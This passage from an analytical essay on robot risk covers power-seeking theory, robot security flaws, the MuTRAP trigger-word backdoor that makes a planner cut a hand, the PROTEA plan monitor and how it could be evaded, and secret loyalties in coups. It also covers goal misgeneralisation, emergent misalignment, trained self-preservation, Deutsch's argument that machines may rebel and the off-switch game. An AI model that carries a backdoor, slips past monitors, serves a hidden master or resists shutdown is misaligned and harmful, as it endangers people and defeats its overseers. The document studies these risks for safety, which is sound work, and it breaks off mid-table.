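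The best-known general argument for separating what a machine can do from what it pursues is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it, claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A planner can use this skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and having more of the skill doesn't determine which goal it pursues.

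Bostrom allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily understand that killing people is wrong and refrain from it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anybody who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. This argument depends on his narrow definition of intelligence, and a critic could complain that the definition simply leaves out moral understanding. But it suits a threat model, because a robot needs to be able to plan in order to hurt people and doesn't need moral wisdom.

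The thesis is much weaker as a prediction. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. He is describing the range of possible machines, most of which nobody will ever build. That range includes highly intelligent robots whose only goal is to fold laundry as well as ones whose goal is to rule. The thesis also doesn't imply that a particular robot can swap one goal for another, since the training that produced its skills may have shaped its goals as well. It does imply that a robot's intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

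### Counting aims

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) try to move from showing what is possible to showing what is typical. Their main concept, retargetability, is similar to redirectability but has a technical definition.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" considers a decision procedure with an adjustable setting, θ, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth. A setting favours one set of outcomes, A, over another, B, if it makes the procedure more likely to pick something in A than something in B. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed way of shuffling the entries of θ turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B.

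Their worked case comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost stands to the left. If Pac-Man goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can end up with a cherry or an apple. A is the single outcome of death, and B contains the two kinds of fruit. Suppose the procedure always picks the outcome with the highest value, and the values are 10, 5 and 0. They can be assigned in six ways:

| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Choice |
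|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man dies in two of the rows. In either one, swapping the values of death and cherry gives a row in which he lives, and so does swapping the values of death and apple. These swaps produce four different rows, so he lives in twice as many rows as he dies in.

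The general theorem works the same way. Suppose for every setting that favours A, there are *n* shuffles that each produce an allowed setting favouring B, and no two results are the same. Then among all the shuffled versions of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. When B is the larger set because it keeps more options open, as staying alive does in Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency towards B power-seeking.

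For a robot, a stop button takes the place of the ghost, and jobs that the robot can finish only if it stays on take the place of the fruit. If there are a hundred different jobs and one outcome in which the robot stops at once, at least a hundred times as many arrangements of the values favour staying on as favour stopping. A robot that can do many tasks can reach more outcomes, which links generality to resistance to being switched off.

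Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about training methods, using the game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an older learning algorithm, can't train a player to leave the first room, so no choice of reward will send the player anywhere else. A better algorithm can train players to reach many rooms, and changing the reward changes where they go. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They also think the agents of their time posed no such danger because those agents couldn't learn the complex series of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

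But "most" in the theorem means most of the ways of shuffling a setting, and makers don't set rewards by shuffling. A maker who wants a robot to stop when asked will look for one of the rare settings that make it do so. The theorem doesn't give the probability that the maker will succeed. The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If cherry and apple counted as one outcome, fruit, the two arrangements of values would split evenly between death and survival.

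The definition doesn't require a procedure to want anything either. A program that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random, ignoring all values, counts as retargetable, and it survives two times out of three. A program that always picks death, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" says that its results don't prove anyone will build a power-seeking machine. It sets aside machines whose goals match human interests, and it treats machines that are retargetable only in their immediate actions, and not in the final outcomes, as less concerning. It also says that it is not yet clear how to apply the theorem to settings with infinitely many states that the agent sees only in part, which roughly describes the settings robots work in.

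They acknowledge that their step from rewards to goals is speculation. It requires that a highly capable trained agent has goals of its own, and that different rewards would have produced different goals. The gap between rewards and goals is even wider for robots that follow instructions, because much of their behaviour depends on sentences that people choose to get jobs done.

### Generality as the power to refuse

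In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that a truly general machine must be able to change its own aims. He defines thinking as creating new explanations. A thinker can't know in advance what a new explanation will look like, so no fixed test can guide the search. Aims are ideas too, and a thinker improves them along the way. A program that can't question its own aim therefore can't consider some ideas, and Deutsch doesn't count it as a general intelligence.

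He contrasts such an intelligence with a chess engine. The engine plays well because its designers have increasingly restricted it to moves that lead towards checkmate. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide not to play, or give up a winning position for a more interesting one. Nobody could prove in advance which thoughts it would never have. Wiener's argument about intelligent slaves is an earlier version of this idea.

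Deutsch concludes that such machines would be people, and that forcing them to obey would be slavery. He thinks they would be morally entitled to rebel and that sooner or later some would. He would give them full human rights and membership of human culture to prevent a "robot apocalypse".

If the argument works, it shows that a machine could disobey but gives little indication of how often it would. Accountants are able to steal from their employers, but most don't. Deutsch agrees that a general intelligence would be as dangerous as a human being, and would have no built-in tendency towards violence if it belonged to an open society.

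The argument also does not apply to existing robots. Deutsch describes all programs to date as totally obedient and unaware of what they are doing. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, which summarises his talk with the literary scholar Clifford Siskin, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress towards general intelligence. On his view, a robot that masters ten thousand household tasks is no closer to refusing one of them. Someone who cites him as a reason to fear a versatile humanoid has confused the ability to do many tasks with general intelligence as he means it.

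Deutsch's picture of AI research is also out of date. He wrote in 2019 that all the effort that had made AI more capable had gone into narrowing its range. But Ai and colleagues found that removing the most diverse fifth of π0.7's training data hurt its performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. Deutsch could fairly reply that these robots can do more tasks but still have no say in their aims. Even so, the chess engine is a poor model of how machines become versatile.

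Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether a very intelligent machine would revise its final goals as it learned. Bostrom thinks it would usually have a reason to protect them, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Deutsch thinks that a mind forced to serve a single purpose becomes worse at dealing with the unexpected. His evidence is that human cultures that enforced conformity stagnated for hundreds of thousands of years, which is weak evidence about machines. The disagreement matters less for safety than it might seem, because a capable machine can keep a bad aim if Bostrom is right and give up a good one if Deutsch is right.

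### Broad ability without an overall goal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposes that people could automate nearly all tasks with "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, and some develop new services when people need them. The whole system can be as capable as a superintelligent agent without being one, so Drexler rejects the assumption behind much of this debate that broad ability has to belong to a single agent with a goal of its own.

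He distinguishes how much a system knows from how much it is trying to do. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but its task remains bounded. He also uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, against the fear that intelligent systems will protect themselves and gather resources, which usually accompanies it. Under the thesis, an intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when the job is done, and such a goal may give it no reason to do either.

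Many current robots fit this description in part. For instance, the task of the two models in the Gemini Robotics system ends once the robot has packed the suitcase. π0.7 runs with a separate high-level policy and a model that generates images of the intended results. We don't have to assume that a system like this wants anything after the task is over.

In the tests by Ai and colleagues, a single general network matched specialised versions of the company's earlier model at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. This is evidence against Drexler's argument that engineers would best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. The result doesn't show that the network has an overall goal, but it does mean that engineers can't always find a separate cutting service to remove or lock.

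A harder problem is that people can join bounded services into a less bounded system. Imagine a warehouse with one service that spots spills, another that drives the robot to them and a third that mops. Each stops when it has finished. Then a manager adds a scheduler with orders to keep the floor clear at all times. No single service has changed, but the system now has an aim that never ends, and a worker who stands in the aisle interferes with that aim. Owners have a commercial reason to want such a system, since they don't want to give every order themselves. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

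The services model also does not protect against human misuse. Drexler says that AI services could empower bad actors, and a service that does whatever its user requests is designed to be easily redirected.

### From many skills to a hostile aim

A person could turn a general robot to harm even if none of these theories is true. He would need access to its instructions or training, a skill that the robot has or can quickly learn, and a way past any refusals its maker has added. The difficulty depends more on the robot's security and who has authority over it than on its intelligence.

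To turn to harm on its own, a robot would need an aim that lasts beyond its current instruction and conflicts with what its operators want, and it would have to be able to act on that aim when they try to correct it. In the robot tests described here, people chose the task each time, whether they gave it as a sentence, a video or a demonstration. Being able to do a thousand tasks on request doesn't give a robot aims of its own. If it did acquire one, its range of skills would give it more ways to pursue that aim.

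A machine does not have to be versatile to acquire an unintended aim. The agent in the coin experiment acquired one, and it had learned to do almost nothing except pursue that aim.

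## Robots turned against people by other people

A person can turn robots against other people from four positions. An outsider can break in, a supplier can hide a behaviour in a model or component, an employee of the maker can use the maker's access, and the owner can give the order.

| Who | Access needed | Robots within reach | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A security flaw or a stolen login | From one nearby robot to every robot on a maker's cloud service | Closing the flaw, changing the keys and removing anything the intruder left |
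| Supplier | A hand in the part before the robot goes into use, and a way to set it off later | Every robot that contains the part | Finding the part and replacing it |
| Insider at the maker | Control over training, updates or keys | Every robot that takes the maker's updates | A clean version from people the insider doesn't control |
| Rightful owner | Ordinary control | All the owner's robots | Somebody with power over the owner |

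A manufacturer can fix the flaw an intruder used, but it may have neither the right nor the means to lock out a government that bought its robots.

### Outsiders who break in

The G1 is a humanoid robot that the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $20,000. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, spent about three months looking for ways to break into it and published his findings in August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his account at length. Laflamme found two ways to gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speakers, one from the robot's local network and another that needs only Bluetooth range, without a password or pairing.

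Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists the Bluetooth flaw in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and the other in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). It rates both as high severity and says they affect firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

Laflamme warns that an intruder with this much control could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds, or tamper with its vision models. The intruder wouldn't need to manipulate the robot's planner to do either.

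He also found that a hacked G1 could attack the next G1 in Bluetooth range without further help from the attacker. He tested this on two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far the attack would spread in a busy warehouse, where some robots would be out of range or running other firmware, and staff might notice the first one misbehaving. Two other researchers had already disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models (two humanoids and two four-legged robots) in September 2025 and said that an infected robot could infect others, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

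Unitree fixed the UniBLEed flaws in stages. Its cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer until July 2026, when it began checking that the customer owned the robot. That kept most strangers out, although Хакер notes that a key obtained before the change would still work. The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version existed (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released one on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself.

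A flaw in a cloud service can let attackers take over robots from much farther away than Bluetooth allows. Three researchers who spoke to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said they had used such a flaw to take over any G1 connected to the internet. Vacuum cleaners are the most numerous robots exposed in this way. Each connected vacuum from the US firm SharkNinja holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought two of them and found that the certificate from one let him control the other, including its camera on models that have one. The cloud checked that a command came from a Shark vacuum but not whether that vacuum was authorized to control another.

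*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the cloud over 24 hours, and that about 674,000 of the devices responded to a probe of the command feature. The 674,000 figure is an estimate of how many robots one person might have reached. However, tokay0 did not take control of those machines, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

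He had reported the flaw on 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware. SharkNinja acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw by 13 July, when he made it public, CyberInsider reports. The company fixed it a week later. The flaw was in the cloud, so one change protected every vacuum at once and owners had nothing to install. But this also meant that owners could not fix the flaw themselves during the 20 weeks SharkNinja took, though they could have disconnected their vacuums.

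A hacked vacuum can spy on a household but is too small to do much physical harm. The G1 can do more damage, but the UniBLEed attack starts with one robot at close range. An attacker who wanted to hurt many people would need a flaw with the reach of the Shark flaw in robots at least as strong as the G1.

The intruder would also want to keep the operators from taking the robots back. Modern Robotics describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One would let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Another exposes the controls, including the emergency stop, to anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix for any of them.

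A group that hacks robots published a wider count in December 2026. Of 255 publicly disclosed flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. The count includes only flaws that researchers found and reported, so the proportions may not hold for robots in general, and some flaws without a confirmed fix may have an unconfirmed one.

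People can also manipulate robots that run on language models with words alone. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) showed that a sign placed where the robot's camera will see it can be enough.

### Suppliers who hide a behaviour

Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University warns in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may end up using one that somebody else trained. He and his colleagues built an example of the danger and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) gave planners for household robots a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

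In this set-up, a general language model on a central server writes the robot's plans, and a small trained add-on adapts the model to household work. The attacker either supplies the add-on's training data or gains access to where it is trained. He cannot touch the robot or the model on the server. Once the robot is in use, he can reach only its instructions, and he has to get a trigger word into them.

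Al Nahian and colleagues tried this with seven language models and two trigger words for each. They scored the attack with a formula:

attack success = harmful steps that appeared ÷ (steps in the harmful plan × requests containing a trigger)

The harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand. Scores ranged from 97.3% to 100%. A plan that stopped before the cut would still get two-thirds credit, but even at the lowest score, at most about 8 plans in 100 can have left out the cut.

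Without a trigger, the planners produced almost no harmful steps. In a household simulator, five planners with the backdoor completed ordinary tasks slightly more often on average than the same planners without it. Results on individual tasks varied a lot, so the backdoor probably didn't improve anything. But a buyer who tested the planner on ordinary tasks would have seen no reason to reject it.

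The team also ran one of the plans on a real one-armed robot with a toy knife and a toy hand. When someone asked it to serve an apple and added a trigger word, the robot put the apple on the chopping board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would succeed against a person who pulls their hand away. The experiments covered only household tasks and left out commercial models such as those behind ChatGPT, which the researchers could not modify.

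A backdoor of this kind could reach every robot that uses the add-on, but each robot would attack only after the trigger word appeared in its instructions. Cancelling the supplier's passwords would not prevent this, because the behaviour is already in the robot's software. The operator has to find and replace the add-on or keep the trigger word out of the robot's instructions, which is difficult without knowing what the word is.

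The same laboratory built a defence that does not depend on knowing the trigger. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge a robot's plan before and during execution. The model goes through the plan step by step, ignores irrelevant objects, and keeps a record of what has changed. The record matters because a harmful plan can consist of harmless-looking steps. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is fine unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it earlier.

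For the test, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and made dangerous versions by adding steps that would, for instance, start a fire or contaminate a drink. In the hardest plans, at least five innocent steps separated the harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. Three of the six language models they tried as judges did well without PROTEA's step-by-step method, simply by reading the whole plan at once:

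| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

PROTEA made these three worse, mainly because they flagged steps such as walking towards a bin as suspicious. It helped the other three, which had caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans when given each plan whole. Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both projects, told Popular Science that the defence was "reasonably accurate".

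In a real kitchen, nearly all plans are harmless, so precision would be much lower and most alarms would be false. Owners who get a false alarm every day may turn the judge off. A supplier could also exploit the judge's misses by testing many harmful plans in private and keeping one that gets through.

Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from the MuTRAP planners, and none of their six kinds of harm was a direct attack on a person. A plan to cut a hand may be easier to recognise than a plan to lose someone's medicine. But PROTEA checks only plans, and an intruder who controls the computer that drives the motors, as Laflamme did, can move the robot without a plan.

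### Insiders at the maker

An employee of a robot's maker can do some things as part of the job that an outsider could do only by exploiting a flaw. Robots accept the maker's updates, so anyone who can alter an update can alter every robot that installs it. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes weak protection of Unitree's updates. An unauthorised person could change an update and the robots would still accept it as genuine. The problem seemed to affect all the company's products in February 2026. Nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, but an employee who prepares the genuine updates would not need such a method, because owners install those willingly.

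*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), discusses a more ambitious kind of tampering called a secret loyalty. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but covertly works for one person, such as the head of the company that trained it. The backdoor in MuTRAP produces a fixed plan when it receives a trigger word, whereas a secretly loyal system could work out for itself which actions would help that person and when it was safe to take them. *AI-Enabled Coups* also raises the concern that AI systems could pass the loyalty on if they come to build their successors.

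MuTRAP makes the first step credible by showing that someone who controls part of the training can hide a harmful behaviour from ordinary tests. It is weak evidence for the remaining steps, because a secretly loyal robot would need to understand its master's interests in unforeseen situations and avoid giving itself away in any of them.

A secret loyalty would outlast the insider's dismissal or arrest, because the system would keep working for that person. Someone would have to discover the loyalty and then train a replacement without using the suspect system. Developers can make such tampering harder by requiring several people to approve each change to training and by letting outside auditors inspect the results.

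If a robot were secretly loyal to someone other than its lawful operator, everyone it attacked, including the operator, might think it was rebelling. This would still be misuse, because the robot would be serving another person.

### Owners and the soldiers who refuse

The rightful owner of a robot population already has the access that anyone else would have to steal or abuse. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to make employers less dependent on human workers, and suggest that the resulting concentration of power could eventually help someone stage a coup with robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop the argument about coups in detail, covering AI systems in general, including military robots.

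They argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems and robots do these jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. The technology writer Jon Stokes has also argued that the trouble with robots is that they will not rebel.

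Human soldiers are an unreliable check on plotters because they often obey. Many coups have succeeded with human troops, and troops have fired on crowds when ordered to. The risk of refusal still deters plotters, partly because they can't be sure who will refuse, and asking people beforehand may expose the plot. A plotter with robots could test in private whether they would obey.

Another objection is that no government has a robot army capable of holding down a country. In 2025 Perlo and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a coup may not need a large force, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. Plotters would then need fewer robots, but they would still depend on human soldiers to stand aside.

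The most direct remedy is to build robots that refuse to help with coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that stop AI systems from giving such help. A robot under such a rule would have to recognise a coup, which is hardest when rival leaders each claim to be the lawful government. An enemy could also feed the robots false evidence that their real commanders were traitors, and an owner with access to the robots' training could train them to comply.

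A robot can refuse an order without fighting back. If it stops moving when its commander orders it to fire on a crowd, it gives the crowd most of the protection that a reluctant soldier would. To arrest the commander, it would have to be able to use force against its own operators, which is the ability that people fear in a revolt. Makers who want a check on coups can therefore design robots to refuse such orders without giving them that ability.

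Governments can also keep the robots obedient but divide the right to command them. If an order to use force needs approval from several people in different institutions, a president or general acting alone cannot give it. This restores some of the need for consent, though a handful of officials would be easier to bribe, threaten or replace than an army. The approval step would also need protection from insiders at the manufacturer, who might be able to remove it in an update.

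Whether obedient robots are more dangerous than robots with aims of their own depends on how one weighs likelihood against severity. Many people have tried to seize power and no robots have, which is a good reason to think a human-led takeover is more likely, but not that it would be worse. A human ruler grows old, can be bargained with and usually wants some people to survive, and none of this may be true of a machine with its own aim. Makers who reduce the risk of a robot-led takeover by perfecting obedience will make their robots more useful to people trying to seize power, unless they also settle who may give the orders.

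### When the hijacker is an AI system

An AI system could take the outsider's place. In the warehouse, a software agent that handles the firm's accounts might find the robots' login and order them to keep people away from the computers it runs on. The robots would follow that order as they would the manager's. Skynet uses the Terminator in the same way.

Some of the necessary skills already exist in software. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente*, describes a security audit of the G1 by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. They reported that an AI agent installed on the robot could move from gathering information about the surrounding computer network to attacking it. An AI hijacker would have to go the other way, from the network to the robot, but both attacks require finding and using weaknesses in unfamiliar systems.

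AI systems are also getting better at finding those weaknesses. Modern Robotics reports that in December 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known flaws in existing software without hints, and some previously unknown ones. Such models could shorten the months of searching that Laflamme needed. An AI coding assistant has already helped someone reach robots he had no right to control. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used one while trying to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller and found that he had access to thousands of others (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

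People chose the task in each of these cases, so none of them shows an AI system deciding to take over robots. If a person tells an AI system to hijack a fleet, the attack is misuse, however much of the work the system does. If an AI system hijacked a fleet because its own goals had diverged from its operators' goals, the robots would still be following commands.

If an AI program broke into the robots' controls, operators could still use the measures that stop a human intruder, such as closing the security flaw, changing the keys or cutting the robots' power. But the police can't arrest a program, and if copies of it are running elsewhere, one of them may look for another flaw. Testing the robots' own models for hostile aims would not help, because the aim would belong to a system outside the robots.

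## Robots whose goals come apart from their operators' goals

During training, a robot can acquire an aim that nobody gave it. Trainers score what a network does but can't directly see why it does it, so they may strengthen any aim that happens to earn a good score. The warehouse robot rewarded for crates per hour came to guard its stop button in this way.

### How training can produce an unintended aim

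The simplest reason a robot's goals might differ from its operators' goals is a mis-stated reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system whose trainers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They based its reward on the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go, and it learned to turn the brick upright and let it fall. Another agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

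Trainers can correct a reward once they notice that a robot is exploiting it, and a bucket is easy to notice. A warehouse robot that drifts between people and the stop button would be harder to notice, because it looks much like a robot that has merely parked in a bad spot.

A robot can also learn an unintended goal when its reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard example, which uses a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent sometimes missed it but still reached the end. They counted these runs separately from runs in which the agent died or got stuck, because dying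 is a failure of skill. A robot that skilfully pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that fails for lack of skill.

A robot with the wrong goal could still finish most of its jobs, so an owner who counted finished jobs would learn little about what it was pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, but it was just picking up coins that lay in its way. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

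The problem was easy to fix in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But the trainers knew that the coin had always been at the end of the level in the original training. In a warehouse, nobody may notice that during training the stop button was always on the same wall, or that every person in the aisle was wearing a yellow vest.

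Robot policies already learn behavior that their operators didn't intend. According to *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a policy can succeed in a scene with several objects by relying on where each object usually lies. Its success hides the fact that it would grasp the wrong object if someone rearranged them. *LangForce* (2026) identifies a "vision shortcut" in training. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task, the network can predict the right movements from the picture alone and ignore the instruction. *LangForce* compares what the network would do with and without the instruction, and trains it to make the instruction matter. These faults are learned habits rather than goals that conflict with the operator's.

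In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to roughly a fifth of a set of chosen questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. Training on equally insecure code did not change the model in this way when the requests explained that the code was for a computer security class, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

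This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is relevant to robots because many planners are language models retrained for a narrow job. Training a planner on recordings of workers skipping safety checks might change more than how it handles those checks. That is an extrapolation, since Betley and colleagues tested a model that writes text and code.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single exchanges in which the model treats its own continued operation as worth preserving. Another AI system then talked to the trained models about shutdown or replacement for up to eight turns. One model, playing a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, argued for keeping itself in service strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it did not refuse or deceive anybody. The researchers had trained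 this behaviour in deliberately, so it was not emergent misalignment, but the effect of a few sentences about self-preservation in the training data carried over to longer and more varied conversations.

### From an aim to resistance

A robot's unintended goal can bring it into conflict with its operators even if the goal has nothing to do with them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that rational agents with many different goals would converge on the same subgoals, including self-preservation, because these subgoals make them more likely to achieve their goals (summarised in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, alongside the orthogonality thesis. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the instrumental goals he identified are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals,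 becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

A robot can have a reason to block its stop button even if staying on is not one of its goals. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 90% chance of clearing its shelf if nobody stops it, and a 20% chance of being stopped. Its chance of clearing the shelf is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Blocking access to the button raises that to 90%, whether the shelf holds medicine or ammunition. This reasoning assumes that the robot chooses its actions only by their effect on the shelf.

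Thorstad disputes that last assumption. He points out that Bostrom's thesis claims both that things such as power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a takeover of humanity also requires a third claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everybody. He says a machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Anyone predicting a takeover has to show that training will produce machines that give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

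This is a good argument against inferring a lasting takeover directly from instrumental goals. It is less useful against the other two outcomes, because a robot can injure a worker at a stop button without wanting power over humanity. The robot would also have to learn the competing values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank through the same training that might have gone wrong.

Thorstad thinks that language models have largely absorbed such values. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which placed agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive, GPT-4o agents that were running out of energy attacked another agent in 83.3% of trials, and in 16.7% when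 the prompt called the situation a game. There were few trials, and three other OpenAI models never attacked under the default prompt. Still, the contrast is a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its answers to moral questions.

### The objection that machines have no drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that fears of an AI takeover mistakenly attribute the psychology of ambitious males to intelligence in general. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas machines didn't evolve that way and nobody has a reason to build those drives into them.

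*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that self-preservation in a machine need not come from a built-in instinct. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot indifferent to its own existence would still avoid being switched off if that prevented it from reaching its goal.

Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* describes an article in which the psychologist Peter J. Marshall answers the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that practically any entity first learns to survive. Marshall argues that natural selection is a historical process and doesn't instruct an individual rabbit to stay alive. The rabbit runs from the fox, and running was useful to its ancestors. So even if a process like selection acted on AI systems, it wouldn't show what continued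 operation means for a single system. His other example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody thinks has a will to live, though it returns to its charger when the battery runs low because its designers found that useful.

Pinker and LeCun are therefore right about a robot like Čapek's Radius, who wants to be master, but their argument doesn't apply to the coffee robot. The difference affects how hard the problem is to fix. A robot with a drive to survive would resist being switched off at any time, while one that resists only so that it can deliver coffee has no reason to resist after the delivery. Its makers might fix the problem by having it give more weight to obeying a stop order than to delivering coffee.

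Even an expendable drone is supposed to reach its target before it is lost, so its designers have good reason to train it to avoid being shot down or jammed. This limits Singer's version of the objection, which was that a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of a military robot. He is surely right about bomb-disposal robots, since no army would buy one that avoids bombs. But a recall order from a drone's own side stops its mission just as enemy jamming would, and a drone trained only on completed missions would not have learned to treat the two differently. Its trainers would have to include recalls in the training and reward it for turning back.

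### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off as a game between the two. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It moves first and can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The person knows which value the action has and never makes a mistake.

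| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

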